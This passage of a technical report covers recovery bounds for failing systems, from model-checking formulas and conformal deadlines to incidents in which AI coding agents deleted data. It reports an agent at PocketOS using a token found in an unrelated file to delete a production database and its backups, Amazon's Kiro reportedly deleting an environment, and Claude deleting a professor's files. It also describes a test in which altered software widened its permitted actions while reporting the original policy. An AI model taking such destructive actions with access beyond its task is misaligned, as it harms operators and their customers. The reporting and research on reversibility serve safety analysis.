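failure ⇒ P≥0.95[¬fail U≤200 up]

The formula means that after a failure, the system has a probability of at least 0.95 of being up again within 200 hours without another failure first. The arrow stands for "implies", ¬ for "not" and U for "until".

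This is a recovery bound with t = 200 hours and p = 0.95, and it specifies details that a contract might leave vague. The model has to satisfy it in every state labelled "failure", so, unlike in the military's tests, quick recovery from common faults can't make up for slow recovery from a rare one. Recovery time ends the first time the system is up, even if it fails again a minute later. The label "failure" has to mark the state after the first failure, and "fail" must mark only a further failure. If both labels covered the same state, the system would break the condition at time zero, however fast the repair.

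### A chip in orbit

Hoque and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, but it is easy to apply to their model of a chip on a spacecraft. The chip's circuits depend on settings stored in memory, and radiation can flip a bit of that memory and disable a circuit. The spacecraft repairs this by scrubbing, which overwrites all the settings from a protected copy. Frequent scrubbing drains power, so on a long mission engineers may prefer to scrub only every few days.

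In the example, the chip runs a signal filter with two adders and two multipliers, and it needs at least one of each. Under worst-case assumptions, radiation disables a given multiplier about once every 12 days and a given adder about once every 38 days. If the system detects the fault, the remaining components take over the work, sometimes at a lower speed. Hoque and colleagues modeled this system in the model checker PRISM and varied the time between scrubs.

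| Mean time between scrubs | Days failed in ten years | Days failed with a spare adder and multiplier | Chance of recovery within 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 52 | 14 | 99.98% |
| 4 days | 425 | 181 | 88% |
| 9 days | 1,049 | 632 | 60% |

The study assumes that the wait for the next scrub is exponentially distributed and that every scrub repairs everything. The last column follows from these assumptions but does not appear in the study. Ignoring further failures during the wait, the chance of recovery within 200 hours is 1 − e^(−200/m), where m is the mean time between scrubs in hours. To meet the example requirement, m can be at most 67 hours. A designer who looked only at availability could easily miss that the spares reduce total downtime by making failures rarer, but don't shorten the wait for the next scrub once the filter has failed.

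The exponential assumption also decides the result for four-day scrubbing. On a fixed schedule, the spacecraft would repair every failure within 96 hours and pass easily, but the model gives 88%, which is too low to pass. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed schedule needs a different kind of model and leave that for future work. The simplification is conservative here, but it would be too optimistic for repairs with a long tail.

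Undetected faults are a separate danger because the filter keeps running in a faulty state. If the system detects 99% of faults, the probability of having no undetected fault in three months is at least 0.83, even with nine days between scrubs. At 95% detection, the probability drops as low as 0.39. The drop is so large because radiation disables around 20 components in three months, so a system that misses one fault in 20 will miss about one on average.

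PRISM also confirmed that the modelled filter can return to full operation from every state it can reach. This holds only because the model's designers assumed that scrubbing always works, that the protected copy stays intact and that components fail independently. The check is useful for finding mistakes in the model, but it provides no evidence that a real chip is always repairable.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2014) include failures beyond repair in *Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites*. In their model, a satellite has a 7.7% chance of needing a newly built replacement within 15 years. The failed satellite can't be recovered, but the service can be restored for people who navigate by it. With three spares, a constellation of 24 satellites has all 24 working 99.958% of the time. So whether a state counts as unrecoverable can depend on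 what has to be recovered.

Peng and colleagues consider this close to the manufacturer's availability figure of 99.88%, although that figure allows nearly three times as much downtime. They also give a 1.2% chance that the constellation falls below 24 satellites within 15 years and an 8.0% chance that it falls below 22. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, since a constellation can't fall below 22 without first falling below 24. PRISM computes its answers numerically instead of estimating them from random samples, but people can still make mistakes when they write the model or copy out the results.

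### Starting just after the disaster

Analysts can handle the words "given D" in a recovery bound in two ways. They can let disasters occur at random within the model, or they can start the model in the state just after one. Cloth and Haverkort, in *Model checking for survivability* (2005), set out to check whether a communication system is survivable, meaning that it can recover from a disaster in time. They start the model just after the disaster and check a formula of this kind:

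disaster ⇒ P≥p[true U≤t service]

"True" sets no condition on what happens before service returns, so the formula requires only that service return within t with probability at least p. The method was illustrated on a model of the Google file system.

Avritzer, Carnevali and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability Evaluation of Gas, Water and Electricity Infrastructures*, call this a GOOD model, for "given the occurrence of disaster", as opposed to a ROOD model, for "random occurrence". They prefer to leave out the process that leads to the disaster because its probability is usually very hard to establish. Cloth points out in *Model Checking Survivability* that analysts need to make this choice carefully. A model that starts after the disaster can't show how often disasters happen, so working out the yearly risk of a late recovery requires a separate estimate of their frequency.

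Analysts also have to specify the state in which the disaster leaves the system. A model of Fukushima that started with no power but with dry switchgear and clear roads would have given a precise but far too optimistic answer. When a disaster can leave the system in several states, the result can also depend on whether analysts use the average or the worst case. Suppose 90% of disasters leave the system in a state with a 99% chance of timely recovery, and 10% leave it in a state with a 70% chance. Overall, 96% of recoveries are on time, which satisfies a recovery bound of 95%. The logical formula with p = 0.95 still fails, because it has to hold in both states.

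The condition before "until" can rule out more than a second failure. Avritzer and colleagues call it the safety condition, and they call the condition after "until" the recovery condition. In their example, a pump fails at the sewage plant in Enschede, in the Netherlands, and repair takes two hours on average. They require that no sewage reaches the streets until a crew repairs the pump, and that the crew does so within 30 hours.

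With exponential repair times, the 30-hour limit hardly matters, since the chance of missing it is about three in ten million. The safety condition is much harder to meet. If incoming water would fill the remaining storage in four hours, the chance of finishing the repair first is 1 − e^(−4/2), or 86%. If heavier rain would fill it in one hour, the chance is 39%. A safety condition can limit the harm done before the deadline, provided people can agree on what must not happen in the meantime.

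### A failure that may never end

A chain with three states is enough to show what an unrecoverable state does to a recovery bound. The system starts in a failed state. Repair occurs at a rate of 1 per hour, and loss to an unrecoverable state at a rate of 0.01 per hour. The two events race each other. Peng and colleagues give the standard formula for the probability that one particular event wins such a race within t hours: its rate divided by the total rate, times 1 − e^(−total rate × t). For repair, that is

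P(T ≤ t) = (1/1.01) × (1 − e^(−1.01t)).

| Hours since the failure | Recovered | Still under repair | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.95% | 36.42% | 0.63% |
| 2 | 85.88% | 13.27% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 97.27% | 1.76% | 0.97% |
| 8 | 98.98% | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| Eventually | 99.01% | 0% | 0.99% |

The system meets a 95% recovery bound at 3.2 hours and a 99% bound at 9.1 hours. It can't meet a 99.5% bound at any deadline, because the probability of recovery never rises above 1/1.01, or about 0.990. Engineers can find this ceiling in a larger model by removing the time limit from the formula and calculating the probability that the system ever recovers. If the ceiling is below the required probability p, extending the deadline won't help. Faster repair raises the ceiling, because repair is more likely to finish before a loss occurs. Doubling the repair rate roughly halves the share of failures that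 end in loss.

Among failures that end in recovery, the mean repair time is 1/1.01 hours, or just over 59 minutes. It would be an hour if loss were impossible, but the failures that last longest are the most likely to end in loss and drop out of the average. Raising the rate of loss shortens the mean further. At 0.1 per hour, the mean is 55 minutes and 9% of failures end in loss. At 1 per hour, the mean is 30 minutes and half of failures end in loss, so comparing these systems by the MTTR of completed repairs would favor the one most likely to be lost.

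Including the lost cases makes the mean infinite, so an operator would see the average keep growing the longer they followed each failure. If they follow every failure for a year and count each lost case as a year of downtime, the average is about 88 hours. If they follow each for two years, it rises to 174 hours, although no repair has become slower. The risk of a loss also accumulates over repeated failures, and the chance of surviving 70 without one is just under one half.

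The calculation is exact given the two rates, but the software would accept any rate, including 0.01 per hour, and the rate of loss is hard to measure. If an operator has recovered from all of 100 failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that end in loss is still about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the share is no more than 1% would take 299 recoveries in a row.

### Deadlines learned from trial runs

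Conformal prediction can set a recovery deadline without estimating rates or choosing a distribution. Engineers make the system fail and recover many times in trials, then use one of the recorded recovery times as the deadline. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026), which applies the method to shared costs, gives the usual rule for an upper limit. With m trial runs and a permitted miss rate of δ, the deadline is the recovery time at position (m + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the shortest. With 99 runs and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the deadline is the 95th shortest recovery time.

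Adding the next real recovery to the 99 trial runs gives 100 recovery times. If nothing distinguishes the new one from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 shortest, in which case it meets the deadline. Ties can only raise this chance. The result holds for any distribution of recovery times, including lognormal and exponential.

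This assumes exchangeability. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) defines a sample as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same when the order of the observations changes. A new recovery must therefore be equally likely to come at any position in the sequence.

To apply the rule to runs that never recover, engineers give them an infinite recovery time and put them at the end of the list. *CopRoute* (2026) does the same when choosing among language models. It gives a query an infinite score if no model succeeds on it, and issues a certificate only if the score at the required rank is finite. With 99 recovery trials, the deadline is finite only if at most four runs never recover. For the three-state chain, the chance of five or more such runs is 0.3%. Engineers can also cautiously assign an infinite time to any run that has not recovered when the trial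 ends.

The 95% is an average over the sets of trial runs that engineers might get, so an unlucky set can produce a deadline that is too short. With 99 runs, there is a 44% chance that the true share of recoveries within the deadline is below 95%, though only a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* distinguishes this average guarantee from one that holds with stated confidence for the trials actually run. For 95% confidence, engineers would have to use the 98th shortest time instead of the 95th. The 59 faultless recovery tests discussed earlier give this stronger kind of assurance, which is the better choice for a buyer with one system and one set of tests.

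In June 2026, Shojaei proposed a conformal certificate for recovery deadlines that builds on the Simplex design. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on uncrewed aircraft, explains the design. A monitor checks an untrusted controller, which may be an AI system, and switches control to a trusted one if the untrusted controller violates a safety property. This arrangement resembles the backup called for in guaranteed safe AI. The switch provides a definite starting point for measuring recovery time, and engineers can trigger it repeatedly in trials, so this kind of system is well suited to calibrating a deadline.

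*Conformal Koopman Certificates for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Consensus on Time-Evolving Graphs* (2026) calibrates a deadline for a related problem, in which a group of agents must agree over a changing network. Engineers estimate a factor ρ by which disagreement shrinks each round. For each trial run, they find the smallest constant C such that disagreement stays below C × ρᵏ times its starting value in every round k they check. The rank rule picks a value of C that should cover a new run. If ρ is 0.8, disagreement falls to 1% of its starting value within 26 rounds when C is 3 and within 29 when C is 6. A poor estimate of ρ leads to a later deadline but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

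This method can certify deadlines beyond the end of the trials only by assuming that, after the early rounds, disagreement never shrinks more slowly than the estimated rate. Agents that came close to agreement and then diverged would violate this assumption. An ordinary list of recovery times doesn't need it, but engineers have to run the trials long enough to see the recoveries.

Both methods need the new run to resemble the trials. *Conformal Koopman Certificates for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Consensus on Time-Evolving Graphs* meets this condition by drawing all starting beliefs and network conditions independently from one fixed distribution, such as the one in use at commissioning. Real failures cannot be controlled this way, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists updating an AI agent after calibration as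 one violation. In the three-state chain, 95% of recoveries finish within 3.2 hours when the mean repair time is 60 minutes. If the mean later rises to 90 minutes, only 87% finish within that deadline, and the original 99 runs would not reveal the change.

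## AI agents that deleted data, and how it was recovered

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent also deleted the backups stored in the same place. PocketOS got the data back about two days later, from a copy it could not access on its own.

### The PocketOS timeline

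PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

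| Time (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 24, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume in nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X |
| By late Saturday | PocketOS is running again on a three-month-old backup |
| Saturday, over 30 hours after the deletion | Crane writes that Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
| Sunday, April 26 | Cooper and Crane make contact, and Railway restores the data within 30 minutes |

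The date of the deletion comes from the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, and the details of Sunday's recovery come from an ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane had been waiting 30 hours when he wrote his post, and by then partial service was back but the data was still missing. Some summaries, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, mistakenly give those 30 hours as the length of the outage.

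Until Sunday, the newest data PocketOS could recover was about 90 days old. That recovery point is 180 times the 12 hours in NIST's sample targets. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

| Measure | With PocketOS's own backup | After Railway's restore |
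|---|---|---|
| Time to get recent data back, from the deletion | Not achieved | 30 to 60 hours |
| Time to get recent data back, from Cooper's contact with Crane | Not achieved | 30 minutes |
| Data lost | About three months | None, according to Railway |

The wait was between 30 and 60 hours, because the database was deleted on Friday afternoon and restored at some point on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's message about the recovery April 27, which suggests that the recovery came late on Sunday. If the wait was 48 hours, the 30-minute restore was about 1% of it. Most of the T2 payment system's outage also passed before staff began the step that worked.

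### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Railway agree on the command that deleted the volume but disagree about how much protection Railway offered. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over a customer's account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including some that work in only one project. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS had ended up with the broadest kind.

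The disagreement about backups matters more for recovery. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one command destroyed both. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for customers, supports him, warning that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups. He said the agent's command had made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. He didn't spell out which copy Railway used or how old it was, so it's unclear whether the command destroyed the ordinary backups, as Crane said, or only made them look unavailable.

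A backup adds almost no protection if the same event would destroy both it and the original, just as spare generators don't help when one flood disables them all. Payment operators have a similar problem when a replica copies corrupted data.

A backup at a distant site is protected from floods, but if the same token controls both copies, it is no safer from an agent than a backup on the same disk. Keeping a copy on a separate service can help. In November 2026, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox.

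### The missing undo

Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake in its dashboard. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data and emailed the customer a link to restore it. Deletions through the API had no such delay. Railway's API documentation warned that the command was permanent, but the agent sent it without checking.

Within a week, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API, a change it announced on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It now delays deleting the backups too. Delayed deletion is one of several ways to make an agent's actions reversible. It would have worked well for PocketOS because Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes.

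The chance of recovering data within the 48-hour recovery window depends on how quickly somebody notices the deletion or reads the email. A volume that an agent deletes at 18:00 on a Friday is permanently gone by 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before staff arrive at 09:00 on Monday.

Later support threads show that the safeguard doesn't cover every deletion. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the delay worked as intended, but the customer kept repeating the command because the success message didn't mention the delay. On June 18, whoszsubham (2026) reported in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* that they had deleted a whole project from the command line. Railway answered that such deletions were still immediate and permanent. Its storage team looked for surviving data, but Railway closed the thread without posting a result. Abdelwahab had written in April that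 "all deletes" now had a 48-hour delay. That may have been true of volumes, but a customer could easily have read it as covering projects.

Commands run inside the database are another exception. In May, docrocket-mad asked for the same help as PocketOS in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a database command had erased a business's bookings, customers and financial records. According to the pinned answer, the volume was intact, so Railway had no deletion to undo. The business's loss was much like that of PocketOS. An agent with a database password could do equal damage without using the API that Railway fixed.

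### Recovery at the host's discretion

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer sent the same API command and deleted the wrong volume (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer asked whether Railway had any copy from before the mistake, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway already kept disaster backups of every customer's data, it may have had a copy of this volume too, but the employee didn't mention one.

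Railway employees told other customers much the same. In *Request for Backup Retrieval of an Accidental Deletion*, booksmartconsultancyltd offered to pay for a recovery, but an employee refused and ruled out any appeal. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, another employee told grygoriiperkhun9075 that Railway did not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. This seems inconsistent with Abdelwahab's post a few weeks later. The employee may have meant only backups that customers can use, but the customer had no way of knowing that.

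Railway stated its policy most clearly after the PocketOS recovery. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, its support bot told a customer, shkumbin, that the company reserved its recovery tools for catastrophic failures of its own platform and made no exceptions for deletions by users. An employee confirmed that Railway couldn't restore deleted projects after two days. shkumbin had deleted the project more than two months earlier, so there may have been nothing left to restore. Under that policy, Railway would have had to refuse PocketOS too, because PocketOS's own agent issued the command using the company's token.

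A host can have good reasons to refuse. Searching disaster backups takes engineers' time, and a customer who deletes personal data often needs it to be gone for good. Public threads also leave out customers who clicked the link in the email and never had to ask. But the difference in treatment has consequences for a recovery bound. Let a be the probability that a usable copy exists, b the probability that the host agrees to use it if it does, and c the probability that the restore then finishes within time t. The probability of recovery in time is

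p = a × b × c.

With a and c both at 99%, p is 98% if the host always agrees and 49% if it agrees half the time. Engineers can measure a and c with restore drills, but not b, the chance that the host agrees, because the host may decide differently for each customer. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views in its first few days. Neither company says the attention influenced the restore, but a customer with no audience can't assume the same result.

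Railway was able to restore PocketOS's data, but it did so at its own discretion. A guarantee would oblige Railway to restore data after stated events and within a stated time. Crane asked for roughly this when he called on hosts to publish recovery commitments.

A customer that keeps its own copies does not depend on the host's decision to restore the data. Railway's guide recommends exporting the database on a schedule and storing the file elsewhere, and says that only such exports survive the deletion of a volume or project. With one export a day, the customer would lose at most about 24 hours of data. The guide also recommends restoring an export into a scratch database and recording how long that took and how old the file was, because those are the "real recovery time and recovery point". Its example creates the storage for the exports within the customer's own Railway project, but the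 guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is safer if an agent might find a token for the whole account.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lost access in one region to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

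Amazon disputed this account. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the interruption as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the Cost Explorer outage to Reuters.

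The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, without denying that Kiro made the change. It attributed the incident to the employee having broader permissions than expected. An agent can take a destructive action because a person gave it too much access, as happened at PocketOS. Calling that an AI error or a user error assigns blame, but for bounding recovery it is more useful to know which actions the permissions allowed. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

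Amazon didn't give a duration, and the 13-hour figure comes from anonymous sources. Even if it is right, it is a poor measure of harm. Going 13 hours without a spending report is an inconvenience for most customers, while a much shorter outage can lose a car rental firm a morning's business.

### A television season that stayed lost

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 confirmed that it had to re-edit the second season of its reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before the premiere. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that the production company Mastiff let an AI agent onto its server and that the agent deleted the finished edit. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed.

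The loss is well established, whatever caused it. The raw footage survived, so editors could remake the season, but they could not recover the original edit. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027, a delay of at least 40 days.

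Whether this counts as a recovery depends on whether TV4 needed a season fit to broadcast, which it will get late and at a high cost, or the finished edit, which is permanently lost. If a bound doesn't specify which of these must be recovered, a company could count months of repeated work as a successful restore.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

News reports can prove that a kind of failure happens, but not how often it happens or how often the data is recovered, because nobody knows how many deletions went unreported. Reporters are also more likely to cover large losses than quick recoveries. Suppose agents cause 1,000 serious deletions and companies recover the data in 990 cases. If reporters cover half of the permanent losses but only one in 100 of the recoveries, they will publish about 15 cases, including five permanent losses. Readers would conclude that a third of deletions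 are permanent, when the true share is 1%.

Incident databases have this bias too. The OECD's monitor collects its cases automatically from news sources, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) page. The monitor's PocketOS entry records significant data loss but not the recovery two days later, so a researcher who counted outcomes from such entries would wrongly count the PocketOS data as unrecovered.

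The cause is often uncertain too. In the thread *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026), a customer told Railway in May that its AI agent had replaced a volume with an empty one. Railway found the data still on the volume and blamed corruption from its own outage. The same month, danniel-porto (2026) reported a wipe in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, but it had never taken effect because the proposed changes had been discarded. A widely read September story about 48,000 deleted files, which TechRadar covered in *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, is based on a Reddit post that no longer exists.

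Hosting companies could provide better data from their own records. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could count how many customers tried to recover one, how many succeeded, and how long after the deletion they noticed. This would include uneventful recoveries that never make the news, but not damage done inside the database, which the host can't distinguish from ordinary use.

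## How AI agent research states and tests recovery

PocketOS found out how recoverable its database was only after an agent had deleted it. Researchers are trying to assess recoverability before harm occurs. Some classify an agent's possible actions by how fully they can be undone, and others deliberately cause failures and record what the agent does next. They have defined recovery carefully and measured a few success rates, but they have set hardly any deadlines for recovery.

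### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes for the actions of AI agents, each with a suggested rule on whether the agent may act without asking. Its examples are real tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled themselves.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act | Reading from a database |
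| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify | Committing a change in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clearing Git's list of changes ready to commit |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | Running any command that writes to a database |

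A class describes an action that succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover tools that malfunction. An action with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect, and any action the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

Exact restoration has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state, so a message to customers is in R4 even if the sender can delete it. A log that contains a field's old value may meet only the first condition. PocketOS failed the second, because only its host could restore the data.

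### Restoration and compensation

R1 requires a return to the exact earlier state, while R2 allows a different state if the difference is limited and the principal, the person or agent responsible for the action, accepts it. The difference may be trivial, such as the empty internal table that remained after Waghmare and Sufi created and deleted a self-numbering table in the database program SQLite. A refund that arrives weeks after a customer needed the money leaves a more serious difference. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't accept the existence of a refund command as proof that an action belongs in R2. The record must include what the compensation costs and what it may leave behind.

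*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a way to automate recovery. Developers pair each action with one that offsets it, such as a booking with a cancellation. The software logs what the agent does, and if the task becomes impossible, it runs the offsetting actions in reverse order. It uses the log because a language model asked to plan the recovery itself may invent steps.

R2's weak point is that it relies on the principal's acceptance. The principal is usually the agent's operator, while the person who lost money or missed a flight may be somebody else. An operator could class an action as compensable even if the people it harms would never agree that a voucher had repaired the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It defines recovery as a planned route from a harmful state to a safe one in which the harm has been repaired "wherever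 possible", and it scores each route by how desirable it is. A score helps an agent choose between imperfect remedies, but a recovery bound also needs a criterion for which remedies count as recovery.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. R4 holds about a fifth of all the tools and 57% of those that change anything. These shares don't show how often agents take irreversible actions, because agents may use some tools far more than others.

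The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi checked them by rating 148 of the tools. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and more lenient for six. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate from 51% to about 74%, mainly because read-only tools are common and easy to classify.

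The disagreement is greatest for the 31 tools that the registry calls exactly restorable, which matter most to recovery. Sufi agreed about one of them and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would notice the change. For example, the specification excludes incidental notifications, so a reviewer who counts them will choose a stricter class.

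Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. For 139 of the tools, Sufi, a co-author, only approved in batches the ratings that an AI system had proposed. A plan to have three people rate the tools independently was not carried out, so there is no evidence yet that two organisations would give the same tool the same class.

The suggested rules would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to recorded benchmark runs, including 770 harmless ones in which the agent had succeeded. Only 119 of those would have finished without a request for approval, compared with 118 under a cruder rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

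### Later work lost in a rollback

An action that meets all three conditions can still be dangerous to undo, because other people keep working after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a legitimate edit themselves and tried three ways of removing the agent's change.

| Recovery method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
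| Restore the whole saved file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Leaves the file alone, mistake included | Leaves the file alone, mistake included |
| Merge the versions | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone, mistake included |

In a database test, the agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state but also destroyed the row. A test that compared only the database's starting and final states would have scored this as a perfect recovery.

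In the Git test, a colleague committed a change after the agent's. The documented undo command removes the latest commit, so it took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. A guard prevented this by first checking whether the latest commit was the agent's and, since it wasn't, blocking the undo.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) cites a user who ran into the same problem. They used the coding agent Aider's undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work.

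Delay therefore lengthens an outage and also makes it less likely that restoring a saved copy is safe. Suppose colleagues edit a file at random, on average once every eight working hours. If somebody notices the agent's mistake after half an hour, there is a 94% chance that nobody has edited the file since and that restoring the saved copy is safe. After 24 working hours, the chance is 5%. A recovery bound that defines success as a return to the earlier state would count a restore as successful even if it erased everything done in between, so the acceptable states have to include legitimate later changes.

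Waghmare and Sufi chose their tests to probe particular claims, so the results show that these failures can happen, but not how often. All the edits also came one after another, so the tests didn't cover a file being saved during a rollback, which would be harder to handle.

### Choosing where to resume

A saved state can be intact and still be the wrong one to use, as payment operators know from corrupted replicas. Suppose an agent saves version A of a document, which passes a required check, and later version B, which fails it. Then a tool crashes. Starting again repeats the work in A, while loading the newest checkpoint means continuing from B. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, propose a contract for this decision with four requirements:

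1. The system distinguishes the states it has saved from the states it may resume from.
2. It chooses a starting state together with a permitted next action, or stops automatic work and gives the reason.
3. It carries out what it decided.
4. It keeps evidence that others can check, and limits repeated attempts.

Zhang and Liu tested the first requirement in four scripted cases and in 20 trials with documents written by a language model. The rules excluded the newest checkpoint in all 24. A system that followed the contract chose the permitted version every time. A system that always loaded the newest checkpoint started from a forbidden version, but in every case it restored that version exactly and produced an acceptable document. Checking only the final document would therefore not have distinguished the two systems.

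The starting point can matter even when the document passes the final check, because the final checks in the model-written trials tested only for particular pieces of text, such as a heading or a number. A forbidden version might contain some other fault that they miss, and starting from an approved version gives some protection against that.

Another study measured how much work a checkpoint saves. When an eight-step task failed at its last step, restarting took 16 attempted actions in total, while resuming from the previous step took nine. For a two-step task, restarting took four and resuming took three.

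The last study tested whether the system stopped when it should. The rules required it to continue in 12 of the 36 runs and to stop in the other 24, either because the approval of every saved state had expired or because an earlier action might already have had an outside effect. The system decided correctly in all 36. The 12 runs were needed because a system that always stopped would have passed the other 24.

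Zhang and Liu also replaced part of the software with a version that widened the list of permitted actions and reported the wider list as the original policy. The run passed inspection because its records agreed with one another. It failed only when the inspector compared the records with a copy of the policy saved before the altered software started, and by then the forbidden action had taken place.

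These perfect scores show that the software follows its designers' rules in cases they constructed, but not that the rules suit real failures. The contract also sets no recovery time or probability, and its studies count actions instead of minutes.

### When a restored agent repeats an outside action

Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, pays a supplier and crashes. Restoring the checkpoint returns the agent to its state before the payment but doesn't reverse the payment. The agent works out its next step again and sends a request that the bank treats as a new payment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep records between tasks, describes this problem, drawing on research by Zheng and colleagues. A restored agent can also reuse a permission that it had already used up. Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to record irreversible effects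 so that the agent reuses the recorded result instead of resending the request.

The same thing can happen without a checkpoint if a confirmation gets lost. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested this with fault injection. They ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault: an outside service carried out the agent's request, but its reply never arrived. They then calculated

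P(success given the fault, and given that the agent succeeds without it).

The second condition separates poor recovery from poor general ability. Agents completed the task in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (84%). In those cases, they recovered from the fault 1,124 times (47%). Recovery meant finishing the task without omitting or duplicating any outside effect. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53% of all their trials.

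A common protection against duplicates is to attach a key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Adding keys raised the recovery rate from 43% to 53%, though with only 12 tasks the difference could be due to chance. But agents recovered every time with the three services that checked the keys, while in five tasks with no protection against duplicates, every retry produced a duplicate. So whether an agent recovers can depend on the company running the service, which the agent's developer doesn't control.

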